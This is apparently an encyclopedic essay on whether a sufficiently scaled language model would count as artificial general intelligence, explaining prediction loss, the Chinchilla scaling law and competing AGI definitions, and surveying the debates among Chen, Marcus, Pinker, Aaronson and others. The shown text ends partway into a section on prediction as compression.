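# Whether a Sufficiently Scaled Language Model Would Be Artificial General Intelligence

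## Language models, prediction loss and the hypothetical larger model

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. "GPT-N" is the nickname for a hypothetical model of the same kind but far larger, continuing OpenAI's series of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Since 2020 researchers and commentators have argued about whether GPT-N would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the broad intellectual competence of a person. Some think that a program can predict human writing very well only by acquiring general intelligence. Others think that imitating text does not amount to general intelligence, or that behaving plausibly on average is not enough for a model to be called AGI.

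People in this argument often use the same term for different machines. Telling these machines apart requires some knowledge of how language models are trained and what the forecasts about larger models predict.

### How a model learns to predict text

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 50,257. To train a model, developers feed it a very large body of unlabelled text. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, also called weights) so that the token that actually came next would have received a little more probability. To generate text with the same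 model, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps for each new token.

Developers track progress by the loss, which is the average surprise per token on text that the model has not seen. The surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and a token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 0.69. Take the sentence "The ice cream melted", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

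| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The | ice | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The ice | cream | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The ice cream | melted | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The surprises add up to 12.90, and dividing by four gives a loss of 3.22. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss, here about 25. On average, this model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. A model that gave "melted" a probability of 0.40 but was otherwise the same would have a loss of 2.88 and a perplexity of about 18. The whole improvement would come from predicting "melted", the one word in the sentence that is easier to predict with some knowledge of ice cream.

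The average prediction loss weights every token equally, regardless of how much predicting it correctly matters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists this among the limitations of its method. Mispredicting a dose in a medical text may add no more to the loss than mispredicting an adjective in a film review.

### From base model to finished system

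A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or four more questions in the same style, because documents of both kinds exist. Brown and colleagues showed that a large base model can still do many tasks if the prompt sets them up. They typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 worked examples, such as clumsy English sentences paired with corrected ones, followed by a new clumsy sentence, and the most likely continuation was a correction. This is called in-context learning. The model uses information in the prompt while its weights stay the same.

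Post-training is any training that comes after text prediction. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers questions by default. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

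In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate working before it answers. Each token of the working becomes input for later tokens, so a longer chain lets the model do more computation on a problem. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, pointed out that such reasoning drastically raises ability without lowering the loss. The loss is measured on the base model, so a finished system can improve a great deal while the loss stays the same.

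### What a scaling law predicts

The case for taking GPT-N seriously began when Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss followed a power law, falling smoothly as they increased parameters, data or computing power. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. They saw no sign of the trend leveling off but noted that it eventually had to, because even an ideal reader could not predict natural language perfectly.

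Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the levelling-off into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The term A/N^α is the added loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited training. The constants A and B scale these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

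The table shows what the formula gives with these values. Gopher and Chinchilla are real models trained with roughly the same computing budget. The other two rows are hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
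| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| Infinitely large, Chinchilla's data | unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.853 |

Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so the model with ten times as much of both takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, and its loss is half as far from the floor. As the last row shows, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's text would do worse than a finite model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. GPT-N therefore has to be trained on more data as well as have more parameters.

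The comparison between the two real models supported this. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it across a wide range of tests. A common rule of thumb from this work is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule is optimal only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run will train a smaller one for much longer.

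Researchers still use the formula routinely, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts poorly when researchers fit it to small training runs and apply it to much larger ones, and that the errors grow with the gap in computing power. This is a problem for the GPT-N thought experiment, which requires a long extrapolation. The value of E is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest. It is a fitted constant, specific to one body of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and OpenAI says that it does not know where the floor lies for its own data.

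Most people want to know what a larger model will be able to do, and predicting that requires a separate argument even if the forecast of its loss is perfect. The scaling-law formula has no term for abilities such as arithmetic or planning. In 2020, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plotted the test scores of eight models from the GPT-3 paper against their losses. Most categories of task improved fairly steadily as loss fell, but arithmetic and unscrambling words did not improve at all at first, and then improved very fast. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in ability. Pachocki, who had OpenAI's loss figures for several generations of models, wrote that it had not been clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

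### How GPT-N became a thought experiment

Kaplan and colleagues published their paper in January 2020, and the GPT-3 paper followed in May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. People who were paying attention were impressed that the loss had kept falling roughly as forecast, and that in-context learning had become much stronger with size, although nobody had designed the model for it. But the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, looking back two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled that the first reaction was mostly scoffing at the expense, and that within half a year researchers were explaining how they had seen GPT-3 coming.

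Gwern argued early for a strong form of the scaling hypothesis, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). According to this form, once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern contrasted this with a weak form, which he attributed to DeepMind, in which scale is necessary but researchers must still find the right algorithm for each component of a mind.

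The strong hypothesis is broader than the claim that GPT-N would be AGI, because it concerns neural networks trained on diverse experience, of which text is only one kind. When asked whether GPT was part of AGI, Gwern answered that it was a big part but not the whole picture. He speculated about a far larger model that took in video and images as well as text and served as the core of a reinforcement-learning agent working on thousands of tasks. In 2025 he added a note that this was roughly what had happened.

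Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, wrote that scaling pure text prediction was likely to hit limits and that developers would probably have to supplement it with another approach. They suggested learning the objective from people, reinforcement learning, and adding images. This was a good forecast of what developers would do, but it does not settle whether they had to do it.

The question took its standard form during 2020, in large part on the web forum LessWrong. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes asked whether any GPT-N could be AGI, given that a transformer (the network design behind GPT-3) performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token. He had very low confidence in his doubts and later warned readers not to assume that he still held them. A later sceptical post, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, describes the idea as common among AI safety researchers,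 though hardly anyone had defended it in detail. The post also notes that the worry was usually about GPT-N plus "a few other things", and these additions turn out to matter a great deal.

### Four machines with one name

People use the name GPT-N for at least four different systems. The first is a larger base model trained only to predict text. The second is a scaffolded model, which is the same base model inside ordinary software that gives it tools, a memory and a control loop. The third is a reinforcement-trained model, whose weights have changed so much after pretraining that its output no longer tracks what a person would most likely have written. The fourth is a perfect predictor of human text, whose loss equals the irreducible loss. Many arguments about GPT-N are about this perfect predictor, although nobody can build it.

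*Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020) describes an early design for a scaffold. Software asks the model to list the available actions and predict what would happen after each one. A search procedure explores sequences of actions and keeps those with the best predicted results. The software then asks the model to break the chosen action into smaller steps and translate those into code or keystrokes. Observations come back as text, and the model periodically summarises them into a running description of the situation, which serves as its memory. The model's weights don't change. Gao thought GPT-3 predicted events too poorly for this to work, and said nobody knew how good a model would have to be.

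To see the differences, suppose someone asks GPT-N to spend a year finding out why a certain battery material degrades.

The larger base model receives this as text to continue. A likely continuation might be a polite reply or a grant proposal, and with a careful prompt it might be an excellent research plan. But the model retains nothing of text that has dropped out of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once (2,048 tokens for GPT-3), and it cannot order a sample or run an analysis. A person could carry out the plan and type in the results, but that person would then be supplying the memory and the control loop, without which the base model cannot run the project, however low its loss.

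A scaffold could change the answer, because software can keep notes for a year, run the analyses that the model writes, and send instructions to a laboratory. The answer then depends on whether the model's predictions are good enough over many thousands of consecutive steps. A base model imitates the whole range of people who write about batteries, including those who are confused or give up, and one bad step can spoil the next month's work.

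Reinforcement learning on long research tasks would address this directly. It would favour any behaviour that raised the score, such as checking a result twice, even if human documents rarely show it. If a reinforcement-trained model in a scaffold then completed the project, that would be strong evidence about the combination of text prediction, reinforcement learning and scaffold, but much weaker evidence that text prediction had been sufficient.

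Given the opening pages of a battery project's notebook, a perfect predictor would produce each possible continuation as often as people would have written it. Some continuations would record a success, but their measurements would be invented, because the predictor has no contact with the battery. Pure mathematics avoids this problem because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on measurements. But if one mathematics project in fifty succeeds, only one continuation in fifty will, unless something in the prompt marks the project as successful. Prediction loss is an average over text that people produce, so a prompt that could never occur in such text doesn't affect it. A predictor with the lowest possible loss could therefore respond to that prompt in any way.

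Today's leading systems are reinforcement-trained models running in scaffolds. As of late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can manage a team of subagents, which are copies of a model that each work on part of a task. Willison (2026) quotes a letter to OpenAI from a pre-release tester, Theo Browne, who gave the system the goal of making a new level for a video game. After two hours, it stopped to ask him which of two obscurely named files one of its subagents should write to. Both the two hours of independent work and the odd question that ended them are little evidence about a base model, because a base model would not have started the task.

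How much of such a system's ability comes from text prediction is disputed. Pachocki describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly as ways to draw out abilities that the base model already has. If so, the achievements of current systems count in favour of scaled-up prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a different conclusion from the company's loss figures. Because the loss improved so little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, he concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The two readings are partly compatible, since an ability can be present in a base model and still take years of work to bring out. But such an ability is of no use to someone who has only the base model, and on that narrower point Mowshowitz's reading seems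 safer.

### Whether it can be built, what it could do, and what to call it

Someone who says "GPT-N will not be AGI" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The claim may be that nobody can build the larger model, which depends on money, computing power and text. One method that Hoffmann and colleagues used implies that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, and another implies more than 1,400 trillion. In 2020, Finnveden estimated that the largest public collection of web text held a little over 1 trillion usable tokens, though he thought other sources could increase the supply at least tenfold. Gwern, despite his enthusiasm, had once found the idea unconvincing because reaching a low enough loss might take more text than exists, though he granted that a model that reached it would have to be intelligent.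 Byrnes's doubts were also partly about feasibility. He accepted that a neural network can in principle imitate any other algorithm, but worried that the imitation might be a million times slower than the original.

The claim may instead be about ability, meaning that developers could build the machine but it would still fail at important tasks. This version of the claim depends most on which of the four machines is meant, and a scaling law for loss is least useful for assessing it.

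The remaining claim concerns what counts as AGI. Finnveden distinguished whether a scaled-up GPT-3 would be more intelligent than people across a vast range of domains from whether it could do economically useful work, one task at a time. A model might automate customer service and routine programming, change the economy substantially, and still be hopeless at forming a long-term plan. Two people could agree on that forecast and still disagree about whether the model was AGI because they defined the term differently.

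## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed the name "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about their field's original aim of building a machine with the full range of human intelligence. A few years later they learned that physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on military automation. The name caught on without an agreed definition.

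The same machine can count as AGI under one of the main definitions and not under another. One example is GPT-N in its plainest form, a larger base model that handles only text, has no scaffold and writes like a capable person on any subject. It can explain a tax rule, draft a short story or find the error in a proof, but it retains nothing that has left its context window.

### Reward across all environments

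Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by experts and boiled them down to an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into mathematics. An agent is any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the rewards from one environment can never add up to more than 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

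Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula is a weighted sum of expected rewards, in which each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

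An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in an environment with 10 bits of complexity adds 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009, to its score. The same reward in a 20-bit environment adds less than a millionth. Doing well across many simple environments therefore raises the score far more than excelling in one complex environment. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which does superbly in one complex environment but fails to exploit trivial patterns in others. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

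Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters because different weights can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of reference machine (in effect, the programming language used to measure program length) can also change the ranking. Nobody can compute K exactly, so any practical test has to approximate the measure, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) attempts to do.

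GPT-N fits this formula's definition of an agent, since it takes a history and gives probabilities for the next symbol. Someone could write out the observations, actions and rewards as text and treat the model's continuation as its next action. In-context learning would let it exploit many patterns, and it would probably score well above Deep Blue. But it would tend to choose the action that would come next in a typical document, which may not earn the most reward. On a long task, the early history would drop out of its context window.

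AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, calculates how likely each environment is, given the history, and then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Text prediction resembles the first step, but nothing in it corresponds to the second.

Even an exact score for GPT-N would not show whether it was AGI, because the formula ranks agents but sets no threshold for counting one as general. Legg and Hutter were unsure that humans would rank very high, since much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. The score is a weighted average in which complicated projects count for little, so an agent could fail at all of them and still score almost as high.

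### Learning speed, paid work and percentiles

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Roughly, his formal measure gives a system more credit the more a task differs from what it has already met, and less credit the more knowledge and practice it needed. By this measure, a player who masters a new board game after 20 games is much more intelligent than one who needs 20 million to reach the same strength.

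Chollet would give GPT-N little credit for writing well on any subject, because its training text covers nearly every subject. He would judge it by how quickly it could learn, from a prompt, a task that no document describes. How quickly GPT-N could do so is a factual question that describing it as a capable writer does not settle. One good result would not be enough either. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test built on Chollet's idea, said that even full marks would not prove AGI.

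OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." GPT-N fails on autonomy because it does nothing until someone gives it text to continue. "Most" work could mean most occupations, hours or wages, and much paid work is physical.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* applies a similar standard, under which an AI counts as AGI if people would rather hire it than a human for almost any job. Todd thought that the leading models of early 2026 clearly fell short. Todd doubted that they already had the raw intelligence and lacked only scaffolding, because some of the gaps looked like gaps in skill, and added that if nobody has built the scaffolding yet, then nobody has AGI yet. The assessment of those models will have dated, but the point about scaffolding applies to GPT-N, because a base model does not become AGI just because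 somebody could build an AGI around it.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale. An "emerging" AGI performs at least as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of these tasks. The next three levels require performance at the 90th percentile, at the 99th percentile, and above that of any human. The paper rates autonomy separately and doesn't require that a system be deployed to count as AGI.

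"Levels of AGI" classed the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI, so GPT-N would be at least that. Whether it would reach the second level, competent AGI, depends largely on whether in-context learning counts as learning a skill, since the model picks up a task from a prompt and loses it when the prompt ends. If it does count, GPT-N might reach that level without lasting memory. Many people who argue over whether GPT-N would be AGI may be disagreeing about which level deserves the name.

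### Ten abilities, scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with adapted tests of ten broad abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and an AI must score 100% to qualify as AGI.

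The table shows their published scores, in percentage points. The last column generously estimates GPT-N's scores by giving it full marks wherever a text-only model with fixed weights could earn them.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-N, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
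| Working memory | 2 | 4 | under 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | under 10 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | under 70 |

GPT-N loses 30 points because it cannot see, hear or store what it learns. It loses a few more because the working-memory tests include images and sounds, and the speed tests include moving a pointer. Better writing could not make up for these points, so its design would still keep a larger text-only model from being AGI, however low its training loss.

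The scores for real models are old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the published figures. The 57% score therefore does not measure the systems of late 2026.

Critics have mostly objected to how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points from the pair, and asks whether a system that can retain nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a plain average lets strengths hide a zero. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5 would have scored zero. These are good reasons to distrust a headline like "57% of the way to AGI", but they do not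 affect the verdict on GPT-N, because a system needs full marks on all ten to qualify.

The choice of abilities is a more serious difficulty. A deaf scholar would lose the points for hearing, but few people would conclude that the scholar lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the typical abilities of an educated adult. Comparing machines with such an adult is reasonable, but someone can lack some of these abilities and still be generally intelligent in any ordinary sense. Lasting memory seems more essential than hearing because so much else that people do depends on it.

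### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, argued the opposite in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and looked for breadth (ability in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (strong performance in each).

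Much of their case rejects proposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that a machine need not be perfect or have mastered every field, because no person meets either standard. Nor must it work like a brain or be superhuman. They then sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in the university's account of the essay. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. In their view, the leading models had met the first two tiers, and people routinely credit one another with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

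GPT-N would easily qualify if it could perform at that second tier. Chen and colleagues hold that intelligence does not require initiative, since an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. They also hold that it does not require much of a body, and cite Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They do not count slow learning against a system, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed a single year. This contradicts Chollet, and no experiment could decide between them, because they disagree about whether intelligence is the ability a system has or the rate at which it gains ability.

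Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous about the essay. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in response to new situations, and found the oracle comparison an inadequate answer. Tim Maudlin argued that an enormous look-up table could give all the right outputs without being intelligent. Daniel Story noticed that the definition shifts, because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do but call the requirement anthropocentric when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body.

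Story's objection is the most damaging to the definition itself, and it also applies to tasks that don't require a body. Remembering what a colleague decided last week is clearly a cognitive task, but GPT-N cannot do it unless someone supplies the information again. The examples of the oracle and Hawking don't answer this objection, because both would remember. The definition's "almost all" allows a few exceptions, so its defenders have to argue that lasting memory is only one task among very many. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the essay moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

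The fullest published reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short letter in *Nature*. They cite Legg and Hutter to argue that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train on them or on similar material, so high scores are weak evidence of such competence.

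They add that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to sort photographs, even new ones, by whether they contain people, but no one supposes that pigeons reason abstractly. In a study of news outlets, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as human judges. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, the humans often withheld a firm judgement, while the models tended to give a confident one.

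Legg and Hutter's formula cannot support the argument about processes, which holds that behaviour is the wrong thing to measure. The formula scores an agent only by its results and puts no limit on its internal workings. The study of news outlets is better evidence than the pigeon example because it found a difference in behaviour. A system that is confident on weak evidence will make worse decisions in some environments, which would lower its score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

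Some of the reply's factual claims are out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models struggled with long tasks and needed people to set up and correct their work. By September 2026, according to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could work on its own for days at tasks that spanned several occupations. That system was built with far more than text prediction, however, so it weakens the reply as a description of current AI but doesn't show that the reply is wrong about the plain GPT-N.

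### Whether general intelligence is a coherent target

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the premise of all these definitions, that there is something to define, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He found most accounts of AGI either circular ("smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" undefined) or mystical (a power to solve any problem).

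The positive argument starts from Pinker's definition of intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a strategy is intelligent therefore depends on both the goal and the environment. A clever basketball strategy for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that is clever under professional rules may be stupid under college rules. Goals have to come from outside the system, and no physical system can know every law of its world. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers should expect "better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose superintelligence. GPT-3 was a superb gadget for extrapolating text, which is a different goal from expressing and understanding intentions.

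Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, the AI could in principle work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If there were also similar versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, and thousands of copies could talk to one another, they would soon dominate the planet's intellectual life. Aaronson thought almost anyone would call that superintelligence. If so, the target is coherent, and the only remaining question is whether anyone can engineer it.

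Pinker replied that current AI was not heading towards a simulated Einstein, and that Einstein himself was not brilliant in many areas, citing his call for a world government. He also argued that speed helps less than it seems to, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity and because science has to wait for experiments. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for finding short cuts through the possible theories, and that its speed would add to that talent. This seems right. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, but it limits how fast science would move more than how intelligent the machine would be.

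Aaronson and Pinker each established something narrower than they wanted. Aaronson showed that people can recognise an extreme case without a definition, as they recognise a heap of sand without knowing how many grains make one. This does not show that intelligence is a single quantity of which a machine can have more or less. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a view closer to Pinker's on that point. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns, which makes it misleading to place machines on a single scale from below human level to above it.

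Legg and Hutter had outlined a normative model of general intelligence fifteen years before Pinker wrote that no logician ever had. Their definition is very close to Pinker's own. They accept that performance depends on goals and environments, then take a weighted sum of it over all of them. Given the problems with Occam's razor and the reference machine, Pinker could still fairly object that the weights are arbitrary, but that objection is much weaker than calling the idea meaningless.

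The simulated Einstein also resembles GPT-N less than Aaronson's description suggests. A simulated brain would have Einstein's memory and persistence, while a model that had only learned to continue his papers and letters might write like him for several pages and have neither. Aaronson describes the simulation by what it would say, which makes it sound like a very good text predictor.

### Transformative but not general

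On LessWrong, some participants in the GPT-N debate took a position between these camps. They granted that a program producing human-level text on demand would be transformative, but they declined to call it AGI if it could not make and follow long plans or remember what it had learned. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had defined "transformative" in 2016 as bringing about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

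Like Finnveden's distinction between broad intelligence and useful work, this view separates a machine's effects from its abilities. One possible objection to it involves people with severe amnesia. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compared the gaps in language models to neurological deficits of this kind and did not think that such deficits show a lack of general intelligence. Yet a person who formed no new memories could hold very few jobs without constant help. The comparison therefore favours Chen and colleagues if AGI is defined by intelligence, but favours OpenAI's charter if AGI is defined by work.

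For some years the label also had legal consequences. Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and that its Azure cloud would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, until AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Verification would end the revenue-sharing agreement. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply.

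The companies replaced these terms on April 27, 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). There is no longer a panel, and OpenAI no longer has to announce AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026).

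OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that September. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept, Huxiu reports. Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues, objected that Huang had given no evidence or definitions, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

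Huxiu takes the continuing dispute over AGI as a sign that it has not arrived, reasoning that a machine that had really crossed the threshold would end the dispute. This does not follow, because the dispute may be only about definitions. The table classes a disagreement as factual if complete knowledge of what GPT-N can do would settle it, and as verbal otherwise.

| Standard | Is the plain GPT-N AGI? | Disagreement about words | Disagreement about facts |
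|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No verdict, only a score | How to weight environments and where to draw the line | How much reward it would earn |
| Efficient learning | Its writing cannot show it | Whether slow learning counts against intelligence | How fast it learns tasks that no document describes |
| Most paid work | No, because it lacks autonomy | What "most" work covers | Whether a scaffolded version would qualify |
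| Levels of AGI | Emerging, perhaps competent | Whether in-context learning counts as learning a skill | How it ranks against skilled adults |
| Ten abilities | No, under 70% | Whether sight, hearing and lasting memory are necessary | None that could change the verdict |
| Breadth and depth | Yes, if it performs at expert level | Whether memory and initiative are necessary | Whether its competence survives unfamiliar problems |
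| Transformative but not general | No | Whether planning and memory are part of intelligence | Whether its effects would be that large |
| Pinker's view | The question is ill-conceived | Whether a mixed set of abilities deserves one name | None |

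## The argument that predicting human text well enough takes general intelligence

The best-known argument that GPT-N would be AGI starts from the training task. People put a great deal of what they know into writing, so a program that predicted their writing perfectly would need most of their abilities. One of the clearest statements of the argument comes from a partial sceptic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft whose author no longer fully endorsed it. It gives the enthusiasts' case four premises:

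1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data, with no new ideas needed, so someone will build the larger models.
2. Loss may keep falling all the way to the irreducible loss, where only true randomness is left.
3. Language modelling is "AGI-complete", meaning that a model that understood every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Falling loss makes models more capable fast enough to matter.

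The word "complete" comes from computer science, where solving a complete problem lets you solve every other problem in its class. One of nostalgebraist's examples is a textbook on étale cohomology, an advanced topic in geometry. A model that could not write one is missing patterns in existing textbooks, so its loss is higher than it could be. Another example is a round table of leading economists, in which the model would have to invent each speaker's arguments and get their biases right.

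The draft accepts the first three premises and doubts the fourth. A noticeable gain in ability might take ten times more computing power or 10^100 times more, and the other premises don't determine which.

Evidence so far has largely supported the first premise. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. In December, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a falling loss curve for the company's models (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, but the loss was falling before the bend too. A bigger problem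 for the premise as stated is that OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research as well as investment in computing, so new ideas seem to have helped a lot.

### Prediction as compression

The claim that language modelling is AGI-complete comes from work on file compression, because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem.

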